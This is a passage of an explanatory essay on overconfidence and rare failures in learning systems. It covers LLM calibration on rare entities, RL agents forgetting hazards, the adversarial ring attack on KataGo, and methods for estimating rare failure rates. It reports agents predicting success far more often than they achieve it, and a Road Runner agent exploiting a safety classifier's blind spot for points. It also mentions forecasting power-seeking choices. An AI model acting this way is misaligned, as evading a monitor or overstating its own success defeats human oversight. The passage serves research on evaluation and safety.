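GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o were always less confident about rare entities than about common ones. With two of the three prompts, however, GPT-4o mini's confidence fell less than its accuracy, so it was more overconfident about rare entities. Reasoning before answering hardly changed its accuracy but made it almost as confident about rare entities as about common ones. GPT-4o was underconfident with every prompt, and more so about rare entities. This is clear evidence against the claim that language models are overconfident in general.

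The size of each gap is less certain than its change from common to rare entities. The uncertainty estimates came from prompts, and as we saw earlier, the wording of such prompts can change the answers considerably. But any effect that is the same for common and rare entities cancels out in the comparison. GPT-4o mini also wrote the questions, although human experts judged 95.5% of a sample of 200 pairs to be sound.

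A stricter measure of accuracy would reduce GPT-4o's underconfidence. For some questions, Qing Zong and colleagues asked the models to judge each of the four options true or false, and counted an answer as correct only if all four judgements were right. GPT-4o's accuracy on rare entities fell from 87% to 56%, close to its stated confidence of 54%. Perhaps its stated confidence reflected its knowledge of the fact rather than its chance of picking the right option. But the extra test included every answer that was right but uncertain. Such answers are probably more common for rare entities, so the method may exaggerate the drop.

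For open models, the same study measured uncertainty by perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a model. For T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = exp( −(1 / T) × Σ log pᵢ )

Perplexity was higher for statements about rare entities in every open model. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) found the same for names alone, across entities ranging from London to the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel. But a model can have high perplexity on Güzel's name and still assign a high probability to one answer about his birthplace. Perplexity is also not a probability of being right, so subtracting accuracy from it does not measure overconfidence.

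Later training may explain why some models are underconfident on rare cases and others are overconfident. Badhe and colleagues write that training on human feedback can make a model hedge or abstain on obscure questions, but can also make it fall back on a generic answer. Hedging would lead to underconfidence, and confident generic answers to overconfidence.

### Difficulty, ability or rarity?

Even when the question is the same, facts about rare entities are harder for a model because its training data contains less about them. The life-expectancy test described earlier gives some idea of how difficulty can affect confidence when rarity stays the same. From the narrowest margin to the widest, accuracy rose by 82 points but the models' average confidence rose by only 46, or about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy.

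If confidence responded just as weakly in PopQA, GPT-5 mini's 30-point fall in accuracy on rare facts would come with a 17-point fall in confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow by 13 points. Its ECE also rose by 13 points. The match is this close partly by luck, because the tasks and models differ and ECE need not equal the gap. Still, it shows that an ordinary hard-easy effect could be large enough to explain the result. But GPT-4o mini's ECE rose by 22 points, more than the roughly 14 this calculation predicts.

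Comparing GPT-4o mini's results on other question sets also suggests that difficulty matters a great deal. Haotian Zong and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on SimpleQA-Verified, whose questions were chosen because models tend to get them wrong.

| Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4o mini | ECE, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 85% | 0.118 |
| PopQA, common third | 54% | 0.264 |
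| PopQA, rare third | 21% | 0.479 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 8% | 0.664 |

Expected calibration error rises steadily as accuracy falls, and the rare facts fit this trend. Rarity may still have an effect, because the harder sets probably contain rarer facts too.

Weak overall ability may also contribute, but it cannot be the only explanation. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini both got about 15% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, but GPT-5 mini had a calibration error of 0.026, compared with 0.118 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, and reasoning models also showed a smaller hard-easy effect in the life-expectancy test.

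Researchers can give a model the same programming problem in a common language and a rare one. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (Singh et al., 2025) found more overconfidence in weaker models and in rare languages. This fits the claim that learners are overconfident on rare cases, but models also solve fewer problems in rare languages. As with people, regression to the mean alone can make the weakest performers look the most overconfident. To separate the effect of rarity from that of accuracy, researchers could add problems in a common language such as Python that are hard enough for a model to get wrong as often as the rare-language ones. The blurred photographs suggested earlier serve the same purpose.

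### Agents that predict their own success

Language-model agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, and overconfidence can lead them to hand over work that fails. Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time.

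More information did not reliably improve the predictions. Estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made in a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Calibration was best when the prompt asked the agent to look for bugs, so the size of the gap between confidence and performance depends partly on how the evaluator asks.

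These results combine rare and common tasks, so they cannot show whether an agent is more overconfident on the rare ones. Suppose an agent attempts 60 common tasks and 40 rare ones, predicts a 77% chance of success on each, and completes 22% of them overall. If it completes 20 common tasks and 2 rare ones, the gap between its predicted and actual success rates is 44 percentage points on the common tasks and 72 on the rare ones. If it completes 10 common tasks and 12 rare ones, the gaps are 60 and 47.

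## Reinforcement-learning agents that stop meeting the hazards they avoid

Most of the networks discussed so far had no influence over their training data. The bird classifier saw the same 5% of exceptions no matter how well it did on them. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so its behaviour determines what it experiences next. If it learns to avoid a hazard, the hazard becomes rarer in its data, and further training can undo what it learned.

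### Values and replay buffers

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Many agents choose actions by estimating their value. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network estimates these values. Training moves each estimate towards the target

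y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. If the action ends the game, there is no next state and the target is just r.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step on a cliff-top path and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Staying on the path is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, while stepping off the edge is worth 1 point at most. The network has to learn this sharp drop in value from the few experiences in which the robot fell.

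DQNs usually learn from a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences. Each training step uses a small random batch from the buffer. When the buffer is full, each new experience replaces the oldest one.

### How success dilutes the warning

Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 experiences and 5% of them are falls. The robot then learns to avoid the edge, so only 0.05% of new experiences are falls. The table shows what happens to the buffer if each batch contains 32 experiences.

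| New experiences since the robot improved | Falls in the buffer | Share of the buffer | Batches with at least one fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5% | 81% |
| 50,000 | 2,525 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 90,000 | 545 | 0.5% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.6% |

Like the exceptions in the bird example, falls have less influence on the average gradient when they are rarer. To outweigh the safe steps, the gradient from a typical fall has to be 19 times as large as that from a typical safe step in the first row, and about 2,000 times as large in the last.

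Even with dilution, the estimate for stepping off the edge rises only if training on safe steps pushes it up, which can happen when the network uses the same weights for both. For example, if the robot gets more points closer to the edge, training raises the estimates for steps in that direction, including the step over the edge. Once that estimate exceeds the one for turning back, the robot falls. New falls then enter the buffer, the robot learns to avoid the edge again, and the cycle repeats.

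The robot therefore corrects an estimate that is too high only after an accident, while an estimate that is too low can last indefinitely because the robot never tries the action.

A larger buffer delays the problem. If the robot kept every experience and never fell again, the original 5,000 falls would still shrink to 0.05% of the buffer after 10 million steps. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that small buffers led to high and unstable forgetting, but that very large ones brought back outdated experiences, which caused moderate forgetting and made learning less efficient.

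In this loop, competence leads to error more directly than in any case described so far. A driver may have a clean record because of luck, but this agent has met the hazard many times and stops meeting it because of its own skill. However, the timing fits the peak claim poorly, because the overestimates would come and go in cycles after the agent had already mastered the hazard at least once.

### Walking off a hill

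Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the loop in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn. The reward each turn equals the player's position, so it is highest at the right-hand end, but a player who goes past either end falls off, which ends the game.

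The DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began moving right from every position. An agent that does this from the middle falls after about 50 turns with about 37 points, while one that hovers around 0.9 earns 45 points every 50 turns indefinitely. The DQN had a similar problem in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect player never drops the pole, but the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

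They argue that shared weights cause the forgetting. An agent that stores a separate value for every state and action in a table never forgets what it has learned about the hazard. This matches the earlier result for simple linear networks, in which learning about canaries affected predictions about salmon only when the two shared weights.

The evidence for each step of the loop is less complete. Lipton and colleagues designed Adventure Seeker to cause forgetting, so their results there do not show how common the problem is. They counted accidents and rewards but did not track the estimated values near the edge, so the upward drift is inferred from the agent's behaviour. They also tried drawing catastrophes from memory more often, which should have helped if dilution were the whole problem, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN. Perhaps the agent also needed more examples of the steps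 before a fall, when it could still turn back.

### One in a billion or three in ten

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found the same kind of relapse in the video game Pong. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. A human watched the agent for about four hours, blocking and penalising every attempt. A classifier trained to imitate the human then took over.

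After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between about one in a billion and three in ten. At the higher probability, it would try the action within three or four frames on average.

This agent learns directly from its latest steps and has no replay buffer, so forgetting does not depend on old experiences leaving one. To find out whether continued learning was responsible, the researchers switched it off in some tests. The agent outputs a probability for each action, and they also compared drawing actions at random according to those probabilities with always taking the most probable action. The table shows the average number of attempted catastrophes per game.

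| How the agent picks actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 | 0 |

Randomness explains some of the attempts, since the frozen agent made a few when it drew its actions at random. But continued learning explains more, and an agent that always took the most probable action made mistakes only while it was learning. This is strong evidence for forgetting in one game, although a frozen agent's record may depend on when the researchers froze it.

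A harsher penalty did not solve the problem. In another test, the agent received a penalty larger than the best total score it could achieve, but nobody blocked its actions. Its rate of catastrophes fell and then settled above zero, since an agent can learn from a penalty only while it keeps getting examples of that penalty.

### Keeping a memory of danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. Half of its training examples come from a permanent store of dangerous states and half from safe ones, so danger never disappears from its data. The agent then learns from the reduced target

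y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear.

In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 games. They also did far better in Cart-Pole when the model warned them 20 steps ahead, because five steps were too few to keep the pole from falling. The fear model raised scores in all three Atari games tested, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as it did without the model.

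The method can also make an agent too cautious. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model, Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε, where ε is an upper bound on how often the best strategy enters the danger zone. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so once ε exceeds 2.5%, λε is greater than 1, the largest possible loss, and the guarantee is uninformative. This is a real limitation in that game because rewards are highest near the edge of the hill.

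Saunders and colleagues' classifier also keeps blocking dangerous actions even if the agent forgets they are dangerous. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the character can die in more varied ways, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed after 16 million frames, when the agent discovered that it could die in the top right corner of the screen without being blocked. Dying there let it replay an easy level for more points. A classifier that detects danger can therefore miss rare cases too, and an agent that gains from those misses will tend to find them.

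The agent's skill also makes such a classifier take longer to train. The human needed about four hours to collect 120 examples of danger in Pong when about one frame in 166 was dangerous. Once the agent had learned to avoid danger, only about one frame in 100,000 was dangerous, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

### Replaying crashes

Another approach makes the agent practise hazards more often than it would normally meet them. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) trained a simulated car to reach a target without hitting the walls or another moving car. The simulated car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps, so they saved the starting positions of attempts that ended badly and started some later attempts from them.

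The car became more cautious, and its estimated values changed noticeably, but its average reward did not improve. It may still have crashed less often. A crash scored -1 and reaching the target scored 1, so a car that reaches the target 85% of the time and crashes 15% of the time averages 0.7. So does one that reaches it 80% of the time, crashes 10% of the time and runs out of time in the rest. The second car is clearly better at avoiding a rare hazard, but average reward doesn't show this. Ferguson and Law also only suspected forgetting, and some crashes may have been unavoidable because their car had noisy sensors and the other car moved at random.

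In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot together with a safety critic, a network that predicts whether the robot will stay upright over the next few steps. They warn that unsafe events become scarce as the robot improves, which could make the critic forget earlier kinds of failure. They therefore keep safe and unsafe experiences in separate buffers and draw only 20% of each training batch from the safe one.

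The critic adjusts the robot's actions when it predicts a fall. With this protection, the robot completed more attempts than standard agents when the researchers pushed it or disturbed its movements. But the method has several other new parts, and Ju and colleagues did not test the separate buffers alone. The critic also did worse in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers pushed the robot, the critic classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground, where it had trained, and 18% on uneven ground.

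Oversampling dangerous states also distorts a critic's probability estimates. Suppose 1% of states are dangerous but look exactly like safe ones. If 80% of the critic's training examples are dangerous, it will estimate the risk at about 80% in every state. Ju and colleagues write that the unsafe buffer helps to maintain calibration, but without a correction for the sampling, it would tend to make the critic overestimate risk. This may be acceptable if the agent falls less often.

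### Separating risk from uncertainty

A safety critic may also rate an action as safe because its training included too few failures of similar actions. The critic in *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) estimates both the risk of an action and its own uncertainty about that risk. If either estimate is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over and moves the robot away from danger. This method applies selective prediction to actions, with recovery in place of abstaining.

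They tested it on a real robot arm that learned to plug in a USB connector. Each method had three training sessions of three hours, and the table shows the average number of unsafe events per session.

| What triggers recovery | Unsafe events | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 71% |
| Risk from a standard critic | 35 | 68% |
| Risk from the new critic | 32 | 66% |
| Risk or uncertainty from the new critic | 15 | 83% |

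Adding an uncertainty estimate halved the number of unsafe events and raised the success rate. The critic's uncertainty also fell as the researchers added training data from one region where failures occurred. It was therefore less confident where it had seen less data, as a learner should be to avoid overconfidence on rare cases.

The critic was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.07 in familiar conditions and 0.09 in unfamiliar ones. But it missed 43% of failing attempts in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 18% in familiar ones.

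### Overestimated value is not overconfidence

An agent can overestimate the value of an action without being confident in its estimate. An estimated value of 50 could mean a certain reward of 50 or an even chance of 100 or nothing, and in either case it doesn't show how much evidence the agent has. An ordinary DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it may act on a very uncertain estimate.

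None of the studies of forgetting measured confidence as a probability of being right. Lipton and colleagues measured accidents and rewards, and Saunders and colleagues measured how likely the agent was to take an action. Ferguson and Law compared estimated values with and without crash replay, but did not check them against actual results. Only the two 2026 robot studies compared predictions of danger with what happened, and neither followed those predictions through a cycle of learning and forgetting. The loop shows that skill can bring back dangerous behaviour, but it remains unclear whether confidence also rises.

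In a game where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected reward is the probability of winning, so an agent that overestimates the value is also overconfident about winning.

### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then explores possible continuations, and the number of positions it considers before a move is called its number of visits.

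Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. Amateurs can easily beat this attacker because it otherwise plays badly.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of these games. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the attacker captured the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. If KataGo's estimate was 99% at some point in the middle of every game, it exceeded KataGo's actual win rate by about 96 percentage points.

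More search helped, but not enough.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. With more search, it judged the decisive positions more accurately.

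KataGo could be beaten at more than one stage of its training, though different stages seem to have different weaknesses. The attacker practised against a series of checkpoints, moving to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Its final strategy worked well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but not against a much earlier one, and an attack that beat the early checkpoint worked poorly on later ones. These win rates do not show at which stage KataGo was most overconfident.

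### Why three defences failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. A very small share of hazard examples can therefore be enough if training keeps including them, which suggests that dilution is most harmful when the examples disappear entirely.

But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against an improved network with 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences against newly trained attackers.

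| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

An earlier network from December 2023 did somewhat better against the attacker trained to beat it. That attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The two networks faced different attackers, so the higher figure for May 2024 does not show that KataGo had become weaker.

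Each defence taught the program about particular rings but apparently not about rings in general. The new attackers varied the size of the ring, its position and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. One attacker also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then could not legally recapture. That attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

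The final program from the nine-round defence lost to new versions of the attack, but with a modest amount of search it could usually beat the earlier attackers. Its training data still included games against all of them. This defence shows most clearly that forgetting was not the problem. Finding attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender against them, so the program trained against only a few kinds of attacker.

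The vision transformer had the same weakness, even though it can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network builds up its view from small neighbouring areas, which might make a large ring hard to recognise, but this result suggests that the network's design isn't the main problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because if neither player knows how to attack a ring, neither will punish the other for building one. KataGo would then have had little chance to learn about rings, whereas the agent in Adventure Seeker learned about the edge and then forgot it. In both cases, the learner's own behaviour kept the hazard out of its data.

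### A stage or a lasting gap?

KataGo plays ordinary positions better than any human but ring positions worse than many amateurs, so by the definition used here it is in the intermediate stage. It was still in that stage in 2022, after years of additional self-play, and remained there after the next 18 months of targeted training. A learner that almost never meets a hazard may stay at this stage indefinitely, like the baggage screener who rarely sees a weapon.

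The gap seems to be narrowing in some respects. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help the attacker. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually solve the problem. Their results cover networks up to May 2024, so may not apply to current versions of KataGo.

These win rates are also a poor guide to how often KataGo fails in normal play, because an adversary chose the cases. People had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The adversary's choice also affects the measured confidence. A program can usually defend against a threat it detects, so an attacker that learns to win will tend to lead it into positions it wrongly rates as safe. Reports of confidence in lost games are therefore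 a selected sample, much like the quiz questions that experimenters picked by hand.

A fairer measure would use ring positions drawn from a fixed set of shapes and sizes, including some in which the ring is safe. KataGo's developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers could test every checkpoint on the same positions and compare its estimated chance of winning with the correct result. This would show whether overconfidence about rings peaked while KataGo was first becoming strong.

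## Finding rare failures and estimating their rate

People used KataGo as a training partner for years before an adversary exposed its weakness with rings of stones. A clean record does put a limit on how often a system fails, but the limit is looser than it may seem. As with the drivers' clean records earlier, a system that fails in a share p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

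(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time.

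Treating the bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose system A passes all 300 of its tests, while system B fails 15 of 3,000. Anyone who compares A's bound of 1% with B's observed rate of 0.5% will choose B, although A may never fail. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the test record with what people already know about the system. Assuming no prior knowledge still requires choosing how to express that ignorance, and two standard ways give A an average failure rate of 0.33% and 0.17%.

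The number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure rate, and measuring the rate takes more tests than bounding it. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) gives the relative error of a single test as √((1 − p)/p), so a standard error of 10% of the true rate requires about 100/p tests.

| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to bound it | Tests needed for a 10% standard error |
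|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

One failure in the middle column would raise the required number by more than half, because the constant would rise from 3 to 4.7. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

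### When deployment differs from the test

The rule of three limits the failure rate only for the mix of cases in the test. If cases of kind k make up a share πₖ of all cases, and the system fails on a share fₖ of them, then

p = Σ πₖ fₖ

Suppose 1 in 1,000 test drives is icy, and a car crashes on every icy drive but no others. Its crash rate is 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of completing 300 test drives without a crash. That result would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the crash rate, which is correct for the test conditions. But in a town where 20% of drives are icy, the same car would crash on 20% of its drives.

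The tests also have to be independent. If a car behaves the same way every time it uses a road, ten drives on each of 30 roads may provide little more evidence than one drive on each.

### Drawing hazards more often

Importance sampling tests hazards more often than they occur naturally, then corrects for this with weights. The evaluator chooses a test distribution Q, draws n cases from it, and calculates

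estimated failure rate = (1 / n) × Σ wᵢ fᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if the system fails on case xᵢ and 0 otherwise, and P is the natural distribution of cases. For example, an evaluator could make half of 1,000 test drives icy.

| Road | Natural share | Share of tests | Weight | Drives | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 |
| Not icy | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

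The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or one crash in 5,000 drives, with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate. The evaluator would need about 550,000 ordinary test drives for the same precision. The evaluator can also reuse the results for another town. If 10% of drives there are icy, the weight on ice becomes 0.2 and the estimate becomes 2%. This works only if the evaluator knows how common ice is and the ice in the two towns is similar.

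The method is unreliable when Q seldom includes cases that cause many of the natural failures. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 10,000 drives without ice, so the true rate is about 0.0003. About 95% of the time, the 500 drives without ice include no crash and the estimate is around 0.0002. Otherwise, a single crash with a weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 0.0022, seven times too high. The estimate is right on average but wrong in almost every evaluation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when sampling produces plenty of failures.

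In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) learned Q from a language model's mistakes. They wrote templates for school maths problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They first sampled the versions uniformly, then gave more probability to values that appeared in problems the model got wrong, and repeated this for ten rounds. Finally, they mixed in a share λ of uniformly drawn problems. This caps every weight at 1/λ, so no single failure can dominate the estimate as the crash did above.

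Failures were often concentrated on a few values. For one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes were on problems containing the fraction 2/7. Every fraction was equally common in the test, so a rare failure does not have to come from a rare case.

The benefit depended heavily on this concentration. In the best result, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failure rate with the same precision. This result used the majority vote of 16 answers to each problem, which removes random slips and leaves consistent errors. With four answers, the method gave almost no advantage on the same template. It also gave no advantage on another template, where the model failed 2.6% of the time and its mistakes were more spread out. Where a million tests produced no failures, Kim and colleagues could only report an upper bound on the failure rate of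 5.3 in a million, using a 99% version of the rule of three.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of learning a separate Q. They pause regularly and use signals from inside the model to move more of the sampling budget to partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure. Their estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from ordinary sampling, but the method depends on signals that point towards the right failures.

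### Searching for failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict where an agent would fail. They tested simulated humanoids, which had to stand without falling, and cars in a racing simulator. A typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Even 300,000 random tests, more than the number of attempts used to train it, would have a 7% chance of finding no falls.

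To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks for the car, or 10,000 random starting poses for the humanoid. They ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk and repeated this until the agent failed. The table shows the average number of runs needed to find a failure, for the median of five agents.

| Agent | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 |
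| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

They also tried rerunning the starting poses that had made the humanoid fall during training. Finding a failure this way took a median of about 10,000 runs, and they found none for one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle the particular poses it has practised and still fall from similar ones.

The failure rate among cases chosen by a search can be much higher than the natural rate. The car crashed on about one in five of the tracks chosen by the search, but on only one in 1,000 random tracks.

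To recover the natural rate, Uesato and colleagues combined the predictor with importance sampling. They drew random starting conditions x, kept each with probability √f(x), where f(x) is its predicted chance of failure, and ran the agent T times on those they kept. They then calculated

estimated failure rate = (Z / T) × Σ Cₜ / √f(xₜ)

Cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f(x) over many random starting conditions. Because of the square root, a condition 100 times as likely to cause failure gets 10 times as many tests. The square root gives the most precise estimate when the outcome also depends on chance events the evaluator cannot control.

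Estimating the car's failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 runs, compared with 11,000 random ones. The humanoid took 15,000 instead of 510,000. Kim and colleagues cite later work by Arief and colleagues (2021), who applied the iterative method used for the maths problems to safety-critical physical systems. That method would have been of little use for the humanoid, because it needs some failures to start from and Q stays the same in any round without them.

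### Predictors trained on earlier checkpoints

The final humanoid fell too rarely to provide enough examples for a predictor, so Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier in its training. This works if the risk is roughly a product of two parts,

risk = g(x) × h(θ)

where g depends only on the starting condition x and h only on the version θ of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often, it provides 100 times as many examples for learning g. Errors in h don't matter, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the estimated failure rate unchanged.

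The predictor can miss a failure if the later agent fails in different places from the earlier one. Suppose an early car crashed on sharp bends, which make up 10% of starts. The predictor therefore predicts a 25% crash risk on bends and 0.01% everywhere else. The final car has mastered bends but drives faster and crashes on 20% of tunnel starts, which make up 1% of all starts. Out of 1,000 tests guided by the predictor, about two take place in tunnels, compared with ten in random testing. The guided tests have a 71% chance of finding no tunnel crash, compared with 14% for the random tests.

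Such changes do occur. As described earlier, an attack that beat an early version of KataGo worked poorly on later ones. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of a humanoid from different points in training and found that reliability did not improve steadily. The last version was not the most reliable, so an evaluator cannot safely infer its failure rate or weak spots from earlier tests. Lam and Meesena warn that importance sampling can perform very badly when its settings do not suit the current system. An evaluator who retrains a system should therefore recheck the sampling distribution.

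Uesato's team designed the humanoid's predictor to assign higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests if those find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing and would help with the tunnels, but random tests would probably still miss a new one-in-a-million failure.

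### Extrapolating from near misses

A search may turn up failures too rare ever to matter and overlook others because it looks in the wrong place. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead predicted the worst cases in a large deployment from near misses in a small test. They measured the probability p that each test query would produce an unwanted response and converted it to a score:

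ψ = −log(−log p)

They then took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a higher score. About one query in n should score above the point where S = 1/n, so the forecast for the riskiest of n queries is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the line predicts the other two.

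| Number of queries | Highest score ψ | Chance that the riskiest query causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |

Many tiny risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted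 a bell curve to all the scores.

Forecasts of misaligned choices, such as seeking power, had an average error of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no test prompt had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The experiments assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also from 2026, reports successful forecasts for unseen queries, but its deployment set was only about twice the size of its evaluation set.

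In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify three sources of error in the method. The ten highest scores vary by chance, which tends to make forecasts too high. The true relationship may be curved, which can make them too high or too low. The test may also lack a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, which makes forecasts too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven language models they tested.

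The most serious problem in estimating rare hazards is that a test may lack the kind of input that causes them. The network that relies on the background would assign very little probability to wrong labels on ordinary photographs of birds, then misclassify a duck in a wood with 95% confidence. A test without such ducks contains no near misses that point to this failure. Schwarzer and Niekum note that no forecasting method can predict risks on rare inputs from common ones if the two are unrelated.

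Another form of extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, allows for curvature. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, model how far losses exceed a high threshold u:

P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

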